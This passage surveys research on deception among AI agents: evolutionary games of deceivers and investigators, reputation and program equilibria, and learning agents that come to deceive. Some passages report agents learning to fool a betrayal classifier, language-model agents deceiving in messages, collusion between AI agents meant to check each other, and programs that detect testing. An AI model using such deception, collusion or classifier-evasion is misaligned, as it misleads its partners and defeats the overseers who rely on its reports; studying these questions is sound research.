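### When deceivers win, cycle or disappear

The signs in the table of margins are enough to show what happens at each cost of deceiving:

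- If θ is below 0.25, deceivers beat both other strategies, and deception is an ESS.
- If θ is between 0.25 and 0.5, deceivers beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators and investigators beat deceivers.
- If θ is above 0.5, truth-tellers beat both other strategies, and honesty is an ESS.

So even among rivals, deception is an ESS only if deceiving costs less than checking.

Take θ = 0.4, in the middle range, and let d, t and i be the shares of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. Deceivers earn 0.1t − 0.15i on average, and truth-tellers earn 0.25i − 0.1d. The difference is 0.1(t + d) − 0.4i. Since t + d = 1 − i, this equals 0.1 − 0.5i, which depends only on the share of investigators. The other two comparisons also depend only on the share of the third strategy:

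- Deceivers do better than truth-tellers while investigators make up less than 20% of the population.
- Investigators do better than deceivers while truth-tellers make up less than 30%.
- Truth-tellers do better than investigators while deceivers make up less than 50%.

All three strategies therefore earn the same when the population is 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. Under the replicator equation, the population circles this rest point, and its average mix over a full cycle equals that point, as in the earlier example of deceiving and checking. Song, Sarkadi and Han found similar cycles in simulations of 900 agents, whether the agents all interacted with one another, sat on a grid or formed a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few.

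Within the middle range, the deceivers' average share is γ/β, which doesn't depend on θ, the cost of deceiving. Raising θ from 0.3 to 0.45 leaves their share at 50%. Truth-tellers rise from 10% to 40%, and investigators fall from 40% to 10%, because fewer investigators are needed to hold the deceivers back. Halving γ, the cost of checking, cuts the deceivers' average share to 25%.

### A penalty that helps deceivers

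The game also includes a penalty for exposed deceivers, whose size is ε. As printed, a deceiver that meets an investigator receives

γ − θ − ε(γ − θ) = (1 − ε)(γ − θ)

With θ = 0.4, the deceiver loses by 0.15 when there is no penalty and by only 0.03 when ε = 0.8. Whenever deceiving costs more than checking, the "penalty" reduces the deceiver's loss. Setting the three average payoffs equal again shows the effect on the rest point.

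| Penalty, ε | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 8% | 26% |

In the simulations, larger penalties likewise moved the populations from truth-telling towards a mix of deceivers and investigators. Song, Sarkadi and Han conclude that exposure penalties change the cycle without ending it.

The formula explains why the penalties made things worse, but the cycle would continue even with a real penalty. Suppose an exposed deceiver lost an extra 0.5, so that investigators beat deceivers by 0.65. The rest point would move to 25% deceivers, 65% truth-tellers and 10% investigators. That is a large improvement, but truth-tellers would still beat investigators because checking lowers an investigator's payoff, and deceivers would still beat truth-tellers. A real penalty would matter most when θ is below 0.25, because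 a penalty above 0.25 − θ would let investigators beat deceivers, and deception would no longer be an ESS. The penalty as printed can do this only if ε is above 1.

### Adding agents that never change

Song, Sarkadi and Han tested whether adding AI agents that always tell the truth would stop the cycle. They fixed the strategy of some randomly chosen agents (the committed agents) while the rest (the adaptive agents) went on imitating one another. They used θ = 0.4 and no penalty, and averaged 20 runs for each setting. Committed truth-tellers increased deception among the adaptive agents, while committed investigators increased honesty. The table gives the strongest effects they report (for the scale-free network, the strongest at low numbers of committed agents).

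| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Adaptive deceivers | Committed investigators | Adaptive truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Everyone connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

The paper's explanation for the first result is that committed truth-tellers give deceivers a permanent supply of victims. The margins suggest that the damage truth-tellers do to investigators matters even more. A deceiver that meets a truth-teller comes out 0.1 ahead, while an investigator that meets one ends up 0.25 behind.

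The thresholds from the previous subsection predict where the effects peak when all agents are connected to each other. If committed truth-tellers make up more than 30% of the population, investigators can never do better than deceivers, so the investigators die out and all the adaptive agents end up deceiving. If committed investigators make up more than 20%, deceivers can never do better than truth-tellers, so all the adaptive agents end up honest. In the simulations, the effects peaked at exactly 30% committed truth-tellers and 20% committed investigators.

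However, according to the thresholds, nearly 100% of the adaptive agents should deceive or tell the truth beyond those points, not 70% or 80%. Dividing by the whole population, including the committed agents, gives the lower figures. The paper describes its percentages as shares of the adaptive agents, but they may be shares of the whole population. On the grid, 85.1% of the whole population would be about 98% of the adaptive agents.

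This matters because Song, Sarkadi and Han found that effects weakened beyond the peak, and they recommend calibrating the number of committed agents instead of maximising it. If the percentages are shares of the whole population, some of that decline comes from having fewer adaptive agents to count. In that case, extra investigators would be unnecessary but wouldn't bring deception back.

The networks are also hard to compare because they differ in how strongly payoffs drive imitation as well as in who meets whom. Agents add up their payoffs over all their partners, and imitation depends on the total. On the grid, an agent whose total payoff is 0.1 below a neighbour's copies that neighbour 73% of the time. When everyone is connected, an advantage of 0.01 per partner adds up to about 9 over 899 partners, which makes copying practically certain. In the scale-free network, 1% of the population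 is only nine agents, so the results may depend heavily on whether one of them happens to occupy a well-connected position.

As in the public goods model, investigators never make mistakes, so the results probably overstate how much real fact-checkers would help.

### Reasoning about the other side

Truth-tellers in the Deceiver's Game believe whatever they hear, but real targets can consider what the speaker knows and wants, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. They have good reason to do so, because judging people by cues such as facial expressions detects deception only slightly better than chance, according to research that Sarkadi reviews.

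Deceivers need theory of mind as well. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how a software agent could use it when a target asks a question:

1. The deceiver considers a possible answer and adds it to its model of what the target believes.
2. It works out what the target would conclude. If this is not the false belief it wants, it tries another answer.
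3. It estimates its chance of success by multiplying two probabilities, one for how far the target trusts it and one for how accurate its model of the target is.
4. It gives the answer if the estimate is high enough. If no answer qualifies, it does not attempt deception.

If trust is 0.8 and the model's accuracy is 0.7, the estimate is 0.56. That is enough for a "reckless" deceiver, which needs at least 0.25, but not for a "cautious" one, which needs 0.75. Similarly, credulous targets believe an answer if their trust is at least 0.25, while sceptical ones require 0.75. A target that distrusts the speaker concludes the opposite of what it hears, so a deceiver that recognised this could mislead it by telling the truth.

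Sarkadi and colleagues also argue that without a model of the target, a speaker can cause a false belief only by accident, which isn't deception. They don't specify how an agent would estimate the probabilities.

If deceivers and their targets model each other, each has a reason to think one step further than the other. A target learns to ask what the deceiver wants it to believe, the deceiver learns to anticipate that suspicion, and so on. In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), Sarkadi simulated the evolution of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which produced an arms race.

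Such a race can stop if the burden of deeper reasoning outweighs its benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma example from Heller and Mohlin, a successful deception added 2 to the deceiver's payoff, but the reasoning it required took away at least 2.4, so nobody benefited from acquiring the skill. Among rivals the gain would be 5, because a deceiver that exploits a cooperator finishes 5 ahead instead of level, and the same burden would no longer protect cooperation.

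The less sophisticated agent is at a serious disadvantage because, in standard models of this kind of reasoning, it cannot accurately infer the intentions of an agent that reasons more deeply. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains this limitation and proposes a defence based on detecting anomalies. A target may notice that its partner's behaviour doesn't fit its expectations even if it cannot work out what the partner is planning.

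Song, Sarkadi and Han think that this helps only if agents care about their own payoffs, and that deceivers willing to harm others at their own expense are probably impossible to deter. Many threats hurt both sides. Suppose a suspicious target threatens to walk away from a deal, which would make each side lose 2. A deceiver that cares about its own payoff has 2 to lose, but a rival has nothing to lose because the gap between them stays the same. The peer-punishers in the 2021 public goods model would have this problem, because they give up 0.7 to reduce a defector's payoff by 0.7.

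Still, "impossible" seems too strong. A fine deters a rival if it lowers the deceiver's payoff sufficiently more than the victim's. A severe penalty can therefore work if imposing it takes little from the victim, or if an outside institution funds it.

### Rivals that stop talking

If two agents care only about their relative payoffs, any belief that helps the sender hurts the receiver. A rational receiver should then ignore everything the sender says, as in the babbling equilibrium. Rivalry gives agents more reason to lie, but an agent that expects to be ignored may not send any messages.

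Something like this may have happened in an experiment from *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, where agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gathered resources and exchanged messages freely. The prompts presented the agents' goals as a story and did not mention deception. Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents and 19.31% for groups with mixed goals. Competing agents communicated less and hoarded resources instead, so the gap between aligned and competing agents was much larger when the researchers counted deception per opportunity (2.22 standard deviations) than per message (0.65).

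This doesn't directly contradict Sarkadi and Lewis, because having a competitive goal in a story is not the same as maximising relative payoff. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, did find that competition made language-model bidders more deceptive as they improved themselves. The results may differ because bidders have to communicate to win, while an agent gathering resources can keep them without saying anything.

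## Repeated play, reputation and binding commitments

In most of the models so far, a deceiver that gets caught loses one deal or pays a fine. If it expects to meet the same partner again, it can also lose everything it would have gained from that partner later.

### How much future honesty needs

Suppose two agents promise to cooperate before every round of a prisoner's dilemma. An honest agent keeps its word until it catches its partner breaking a promise, then defects forever, a strategy called *grim trigger*. A deceiver defects from the start, and its partner detects this with probability d in each round. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one, or alternatively the chance that there is a next round.

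Two honest agents earn R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A deceiver earns T now. In the next round it is either in the same position as before or, if its partner has caught it, earns P from then on. Its total V therefore satisfies

V = T + δ[(1 − d)V + dP/(1 − δ)]

Solving for V and requiring that honesty earn at least as much gives

δd/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

The right side is the deceiver's gain per round before detection divided by its loss per round afterwards. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the gain and loss are both 2, so the right side is 1.

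| Chance of detection per round, d | Smallest δ that keeps agents honest | Expected number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 |

With these payoffs, agents stay honest if they expect the relationship to last at least one round longer than it takes, on average, to detect a deceiver. The same threshold applies to an agent considering a single deception.

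A victim that earns 0 instead of 3 would normally notice at once, so d is below 1 only when results are delayed or partly due to chance. Agents will then sometimes blame an honest partner for bad luck. If cooperation between two honest agents breaks down by mistake with probability f per round, the left side of the condition becomes δ(d − f)/(1 − δ + δf). With d = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the smallest δ rises from 0.83 to 0.91. At δ = 0.91, honest pairs average only about 2.3 points per round, because a false alarm eventually ends their cooperation.

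The argument also holds only if the agents don't know which round is the last. If both know, neither has anything to lose in later rounds by breaking a promise about the last one, so such promises are worthless. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that cooperation fully unravels only if the agents reason about each other's knowledge at least as many levels deep as there are rounds. It therefore matters whether agents in fixed-length experiments, such as the ten-round ones discussed later, know when the game ends.

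Repetition does nothing to restrain the pure rivals of the previous section. They lose nothing when cooperation collapses, so no δ is high enough.

### Deception that repetition protects

Repetition can support many outcomes besides honest cooperation. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) explains the *folk theorem*, a family of results about which average payoffs patient players can sustain in equilibrium. Almost any feasible combination qualifies if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it, which is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma.

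For example, one agent could break its promise every third round while its partner always cooperates, with both defecting forever if either departs from this pattern. The first agent averages 3.67 per round and its partner averages 2, which is still more than the 1 the partner would get from permanent mutual defection. The partner knows when to expect the broken promises, so the false promises don't deceive it.

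Repeated play can also help sustain deception of outsiders. Suppose two sellers tell customers the same false story, and either could win extra business by revealing the truth. Between the sellers, keeping up the story is cooperation and revealing the truth is defection. The condition derived above then determines when the story will last, with d now the chance that one seller detects the other revealing the truth.

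*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI agents that are supposed to check one another. If two such agents are each tempted to report the other, colluding against the overseer is mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and the folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium agents will reach. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, experiments with standard learning algorithms have tended to end in mutual defection.

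### Reputation among changing partners

When agents keep changing partners, a victim may never get the chance to retaliate, but later partners can refuse to cooperate if they learn what happened. The condition above still applies if d is the chance that later partners find out. If victims always notice a broken promise but only one report in five reaches later partners, d is 0.2 and δ must again be at least 0.83. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as a valuable asset that an agent puts up as collateral.

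Cooperation sustained by reputation can be fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. Gradually changing the model's parameters caused the largest group that could sustain cooperation to shrink suddenly from everyone to no one.

A list of past actions can also mislead, because an agent that rightly defects on a known deceiver looks like a deceiver itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium under a rule called *standing*. Every agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting when all its partners were good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones. To apply the rule, they need to know about their partners' past partners, those partners' own partners, and so on.

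One way a deceiver can get around a reputation system is to discard its identity and start again under a new one. If getting a new identity lowers its payoff by F and others trust newcomers immediately, breaking a promise gains T − R now and risks only F in the next round, so honesty requires δdF ≥ T − R. At δ = 0.9, F must be at least 2.2 points if detection is certain (d = 1) and 11.1 if d = 0.2. Software can often create a new account for almost nothing. Others could require a few rounds without cooperation before trusting a newcomer, but honest newcomers would have to go through those rounds too.

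Deceivers can also file false reports. These raise f, the chance that an honest agent loses its good reputation. If others respond by discounting all reports, d, the chance that a deceiver loses its good reputation, falls. Once f is as high as d, a bad reputation is no longer evidence of deception, and no discount factor δ can keep agents honest. Tewolde and colleagues note that everyone else now has to judge a dispute between two agents correctly.

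An agent can keep its promises until a deal is large enough to make betrayal worthwhile. At δ = 0.9 with certain detection, a good reputation is worth 18 points in future rounds. Breaking an ordinary promise gains only 2, so betrayal becomes worthwhile when the stakes are more than nine times the usual size. Partners may offer an agent such a deal because of its long honest record. They can protect themselves by limiting the size of each deal or by requiring a deposit that grows with it.

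### Programs that read each other

Software agents, unlike people, can show a partner the code that will make their decision. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing their own.

The simplest example in the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the argument goes as follows:

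1. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player earns 3.
2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program detects the difference and defects. The player that switched then earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating.
3. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even in a single round.

The equilibrium doesn't require either player to believe a promise, but it is fragile, since one extra space in one program's code would lead to mutual defection. A more flexible program called DupocBot cooperates if it can find a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other's proof.

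Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another solution, which doesn't use proofs. The program cooperates 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. The 1% ensures that two such programs eventually stop simulating each other. A player who submits a program that always defects earns 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, compared with the 3 they would get by submitting the simulating program too.

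Agents will often know much less than this about each other, perhaps only which company built them. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such partial knowledge can be useless. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what its opponent observes, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the ordinary equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection, because a cooperative program could be swapped for a defecting one that looks the same. Testing a program beforehand has the same weakness if the program can detect that it is being tested.

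In one set of prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the level of cooperation that could be sustained in equilibrium and the level that replicator dynamics selected. The same effect that helps two agents trust each other could also help them collude when an overseer is trying to stop them.

Reading an opponent's code helps an agent only if the agent understands it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time with the programs' class names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. In another experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other and revised them after seeing the opponent's previous code.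 Only agents instructed to deceive when it was beneficial used feints, and they did not substantially outperform their opponents.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The 239 programs came from a public library and were not designed to mislead a reader. All the agents in the second experiment ran on the same model, Kimi K2. Newer models are much better at programming, which helps agents write misleading code as well as read it.

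### Commitments, mediators and copies

Agents can also bind themselves in small steps. In slides titled *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer gives an example with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Two agents take turns adding a permanent line of code that says "with probability 40%, cooperate". Each line applies only if none of the agent's earlier lines has made it cooperate. If the second agent refuses to add its first line, it earns at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If both keep adding lines, their payoffs approach 2. The steps must be small enough for this to work. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent would eventually gain by stopping if each line's probability were 40%, but not if it were 30%.

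A *mediator* is a third party that can act for the players. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 3 and staying out earns at most 1. If the partner stays out, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than staying out.

A *contract* changes the payoffs instead. Suppose each agent that cooperates receives 2.5 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still earns 3, but an agent that exploits a cooperator earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Cooperating is also better against a defector, since it earns 2.5 instead of 1.

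Identical copies of an agent might cooperate without any of these devices. An agent could reason that its copy will probably make the same choice it does. If their choices match with probability ρ, the agent expects 3ρ from cooperating and ρ + 5(1 − ρ) from defecting, so cooperating looks better when ρ is above 5/7, or about 71%. *Evidential decision theory* uses this reasoning. *Causal decision theory* instead recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Whether copies can trust each other therefore depends partly on how developers have trained them to reason.

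Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that runs copies of trading agents in a simulated market and fines the agents' owners real money if the copies use a forbidden strategy. An agent that cannot tell the simulation from the real market has to assume that any decision may be inspected.

Each of these devices replaces trust in a partner's words with trust in something else.

| Device | What agents must be able to verify | How a deceiver could defeat it |
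|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | What the partner actually did | Hide a broken promise or blame chance |
| Reputation | Past conduct and identity | Change names or file false reports |
| Reading code | That the code shown is the code that will run | Show one program and run another |
| Step-by-step commitment | That nobody can remove earlier lines | Delete its own lines after the partner has committed |
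| Mediator | The mediator's plan and who has delegated | Secretly control the mediator |
| Contract | What each side did, and that payments will follow | Dispute the facts or have no money to pay |
| Copies | That the partner runs the same program in the same situation | Imitate a copy |

### How language models use these mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested four of these mechanisms on six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two other social dilemmas, and were told to maximise their own points. For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after replicator dynamics shifted the population towards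 the more successful models.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, equal mix of models | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, own past only | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected consistently, but the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In theory, repeated play, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation, so the differences in results reflect how well the models used them.

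Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and adding the information that the standing rule requires made it even less effective. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. An agent gains little from an honest record if others don't reward it, so these models would have had less reason to protect their reputations than the theory assumes.

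In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9. This made little difference in repeated play, as expected, because with their payoffs the threshold is 0.5 when everyone observes every action. Testing values below 0.5 would show whether the models respond to future payoffs or just cooperate whenever a game repeats.

*CoopEval* measures cooperation more directly than honesty. It leaves out cheap talk because defection remains dominant however much the players talk, so the agents could not make non-binding promises and break them. The mediators and contracts also worked exactly as described. Agents would probably cooperate less if they could tamper with the mediator or dispute the facts.

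### Honest communication in cooperative AI research

Research agendas for cooperative AI differ in how much they rely on honest communication. Conitzer and Oesterheld focus on making cooperation rational, often with mechanisms that would work even if the agents did not believe each other's statements. Dafoe and colleagues treat communication as one of four capabilities that cooperation needs, along with understanding, commitment and institutions. They say the fundamental problem for communication is the incentive to deceive when interests partly conflict.

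They suggest several responses. AI systems could help design strategy-proof rules, like those of the second-price auction, for more complicated settings. Cryptography could let an agent share information for one narrow purpose without revealing the rest. Tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could settle what happened in an accident. Society will also have to decide what norms machines should follow, such as disclosing that they are machines or committing to avoid deception. A strict commitment to avoid deception would rule out the beneficial deception (discussed in a later section) that some researchers propose to allow.

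Dafoe and colleagues also look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. They think cheap talk may be one, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. But being able to ignore a channel protects receivers only on average. In the earlier example where 70% of senders were honest, receivers gained by believing every message, and every lie still succeeded.

To cooperate through communication when interests conflict, an agent must learn to send messages that others take to be honest and to recognise when others are deceiving it. Training it in these abilities would also make it a better deceiver.

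## How learning leads agents to deceive

Contracts, reputations and readable code change which strategies are in equilibrium. But learning agents may not reach an equilibrium, because each one learns from what the others happened to do during training.

Agents can fail to learn an equilibrium even when neither deceives the other, as in a game called Escape Room. Two agents start in a room with a lever and a door. Going to the door earns 10 if the other agent is pulling the lever and loses 1 if it is not. Pulling the lever always loses 1, and staying put earns 0. The only equilibrium is for both to stay put, because pulling the lever always loses 1 and so does going to the door when nobody pulls it. But Chelărescu (2021) trained two independent agents on this game in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and both learned to go to the door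 and lose 1.

Agents try actions at random early in training, so one of them occasionally pulls the lever. Going to the door has a positive average payoff if the other agent pulls the lever more than one time in eleven (10q > 1 − q, where q is how often it does). Both agents learn to go to the door, and they keep doing so after the random lever-pulling that made it worthwhile has stopped. When Chelărescu cut the prize at the door to 1.1, the threshold rose to almost one half, and both agents learned to stay put.

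Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that if a language model's strategy is a setting of its parameters, there is no theoretical guarantee that a Nash equilibrium exists. They avoid this problem by having agents choose among a small set of prompts, and by adding new prompts that do well against the current mix.

To predict whether agents will deceive, we therefore also need to know which actions earn reward during learning and how quickly the agents that might be deceived adjust.

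### Lying to a partner that never adapts

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) describes a game in which two agents look for food on separate grids of five tiles. Each agent sees only the other's grid and sends the other a message about where the food is. One agent learns by trial and reward, while the other has fixed behavior and always reports truthfully.

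A learner can benefit from lying because the honest agent's food stays uneaten if that agent looks in the wrong place, and it may turn up on the learner's grid in a later round. But an agent that misses food grows hungry and sends less accurate messages, so a learner that starves its partner loses its source of directions.

Over 100,000 training steps, the learner sent more false messages and fewer true ones, and eventually earned more reward per step than its honest partner. The reward had no term for deception. An untrained agent sends some wrong directions by accident, and when one of these leaves food that the agent later eats, training strengthens the behaviour that led to the meal.

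Pittaras counts any message that points to an empty tile as betrayal, so the count includes honest mistakes. But the false messages became more common, and mistakes should become rarer with practice. A bigger limitation is that the partner could not adapt, since a partner that could learn might have started to ignore the messages.

In the earlier example of senders that deceive and receivers that check, the peak share of deceivers depends on how fast each side adapts. Suppose 10% of senders deceive and 10% of receivers check at the start. If both sides adapt at the same speed, the share of deceivers peaks at 77%. If receivers adapt ten times as fast as senders, it peaks at 51%, and if they adapt ten times as slowly, it exceeds 99.9%. The average over a full cycle is a quarter in all three cases, but slow receivers allow long periods in which nearly every sender deceives. If training ends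 during one of those periods, the deployed agents will be deceptive.

Pittaras also trained a classifier to recognise betrayal from records of play, such as hunger levels and messages sent. It scored 68% on a standard accuracy measure (macro F1), compared with 49% for a simple baseline. When Pittaras used the classifier's output to penalise agents during training, their betrayal scores fell almost to zero, apparently because the agents had learned to fool the classifier.

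### Agents that reward each other

In the food game, the learner could influence its partner only through messages. In training methods that also let agents pay each other rewards, the reward of agent j becomes

rⱼ = eⱼ + Σ gᵢⱼ

where eⱼ is its reward from the environment and gᵢⱼ is the incentive it receives from agent i, summed over all the other agents. Each incentive depends on what the giver observes and what the others do. In many versions, the giver loses whatever it gives away.

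Incentives can solve a social dilemma, but an agent can also use them to exploit its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose one agent defects and pays its partner 1.2 each time the partner cooperates. The partner earns 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The payer earns 5 − 1.2 = 3.8, so both agents earn more than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection. If the payer then stops paying, it earns 5 and its partner earns 0 until the partner learns to defect again.

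Chelărescu's review uses the game Harvest to illustrate how such incentives could harm the agents that receive them. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. An agent with an unlimited supply of rewards could give them to the other agents for exploring very little. The others would never find out how many apples they were missing, and the agent could keep most of the harvest or even use it all up.

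Nobody had shown this happening. The review reports no experiments of its own, and the Harvest example only describes what an agent could do. The example also depends on the unlimited supply, since an agent that drew on its own earnings would have to gain more in apples than it gave away. The review's most dramatic evidence shows how much damage one misled agent can do to its team, but it comes from an attack that didn't use incentives. Researchers manipulated what one member of a StarCraft II team observed, which cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

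Chelărescu's later thesis, which includes the Escape Room experiments, does test incentives. It measures exploitation by comparing what an agent earns with incentives to what it would have earned by learning independently:

exploitation = max(0, G_independent − G_incentives)

where G is the total reward in an episode, including any incentives. The test used the version of Escape Room with a prize of 1.1, where independent learners earn 0. One agent learned to pay the other to pull the lever and then stopped paying. The other agent went on pulling the lever and losing 1, while the first kept the whole prize.

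Chelărescu then let agents reject incentive payments. This ended both exploitation and cooperation, and both agents stayed put. Two details of the game may explain why. A payment has to be at least 1 to make pulling the lever worthwhile and at most 1.1 to leave anything for the payer, which is a narrow range to find by trial and error. The payer also lost its payment when the other agent rejected it. With a prize of 10, any payment between 1 and 10 would benefit both agents, so the option to reject payments might do less harm.

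In a more complicated game called Cleanup, the payer lost out. One agent cleaned a river so that apples could grow, while the other harvested the apples and paid the cleaner. The cleaner finished with about +100 and the harvester with −60, although each would have earned about +5 by learning independently. Whenever the harvester tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working.

These results show that agents can learn to exploit each other through incentives, but it is still conjecture that they also deceive each other. Nobody tested whether the payer in Escape Room already intended to stop paying when it made its first payments. It may simply have learned to save money by not paying, before its partner learned that the lever was no longer worth pulling.

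### Steering a rival that is still learning

A deceiver can also exploit a learner's experiments. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that does this and works out when it succeeds. Its main example has two firms that set prices without knowing how customers will respond.

The firms share a market of 100 units, and each unit costs them 30 to make. If x₁ and x₂ are their prices, firm 2 sells 5(x₁ − x₂) units and firm 1 sells the rest. Customers prefer firm 1's product, so firm 2 must charge less to sell anything. Each firm continually moves its price slightly up and down at its own frequency, and raises its base price if its profit rises when the price does. When both firms do this honestly, their prices settle near the Nash equilibrium of 43.33 for firm 1 and 36.67 for firm 2.

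Now suppose that firm 2 discovers firm 1's frequency, ω₁. It adds a copy of firm 1's price movements to its own:

x₂ = u₂ + a[sin(ω₂t) + δ sin(ω₁t)]

Here u₂ is firm 2's base price, a is the size of the movements, and δ controls how strongly firm 2 copies firm 1. If δ is 0.5, firm 2's price rises by half a cent whenever firm 1 tests a price one cent higher. Firm 1 then loses only half as many customers as it otherwise would, and wrongly concludes that customers hardly mind paying more.

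Writing π₁ for firm 1's profit, firm 1 should look for the price at which ∂π₁/∂x₁ is zero. Because of the copied movements, it instead looks for the price at which

∂π₁/∂x₁ + δ ∂π₁/∂x₂ = 0

Firm 2 still responds correctly to the real market. Solving the two firms' conditions together gives

x₁ = 30 + 40/(3 − 2δ)

x₂ = 30 + 20/(3 − 2δ)

Tang and colleagues call this a *deceptive Nash equilibrium*. In this example, it is the Nash equilibrium of a false game in which customers are less sensitive to firm 1's price increases than they really are.

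| δ | Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 (victim) | Profit of firm 2 (deceiver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.33 | 36.67 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 40.00 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 56.67 | 43.33 | 889 | 889 |
| 0.79 | 58.28 | 44.14 | 828 | 1,000 |
| 1.00 | 70.00 | 50.00 | 0 | 2,000 |

Firm 2 doesn't need to know any of these formulas. It chooses a target profit, then raises δ when its profit is below the target and lowers δ when its profit is above it. With a target of 1,000, δ settles at 0.79.

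The victim also gains when δ is between 0 and 0.75. When firm 1 permanently raises its price by 1, firm 2's best response is to raise its own by 0.5. An honest learner ignores this response and so sets its price too low to maximize its profit. At δ = 0.5, the false impression matches firm 2's real long-run response, so firm 1's profit reaches its maximum. Tang and colleagues call deception in this range benevolent, although at δ = 0.5 customers pay 4,500 for the same 100 units that would otherwise have cost them 4,111.

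The main theorem guarantees that prices settle near the deceptive equilibrium under these conditions:

- The firms' price movements are small and fast, and their frequencies differ.
- The deceiver adjusts δ much more slowly than the firms adjust their prices.
- The deceiver's target profit is attainable.
- Prices and δ start close enough to their final values.

In this market, prices can settle only if δ is below 1.5. As the deceiver's target profit rises, δ gets closer to that limit, and prices settle from a smaller range of starting points. Firm 1 sells nothing when δ = 1 and would have to sell a negative amount above that, so the deceiver can earn at most 2,000. Tang and colleagues conclude that a greedy deceiver can attain any profit it wants, but only because their equations allow firm 1's sales to be negative.

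Some games are immune. Suppose that a victim wants to minimise a cost, which changes at the rate 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 when it changes its own action and at the rate x₁ + x₂/3 + 7/3 when its rival changes its action. The second rate is exactly a third of the first, so adding δ times the second to the first gives

(1 + δ/3)(3x₁ + x₂ + 7)

This is zero in the same places as before, so the victim's choices don't change unless δ is −3. In general, a victim in this type of game is immune if the two rates are always proportional. This is rare, and it never happens in the two-firm market, whatever the costs or customer preferences.

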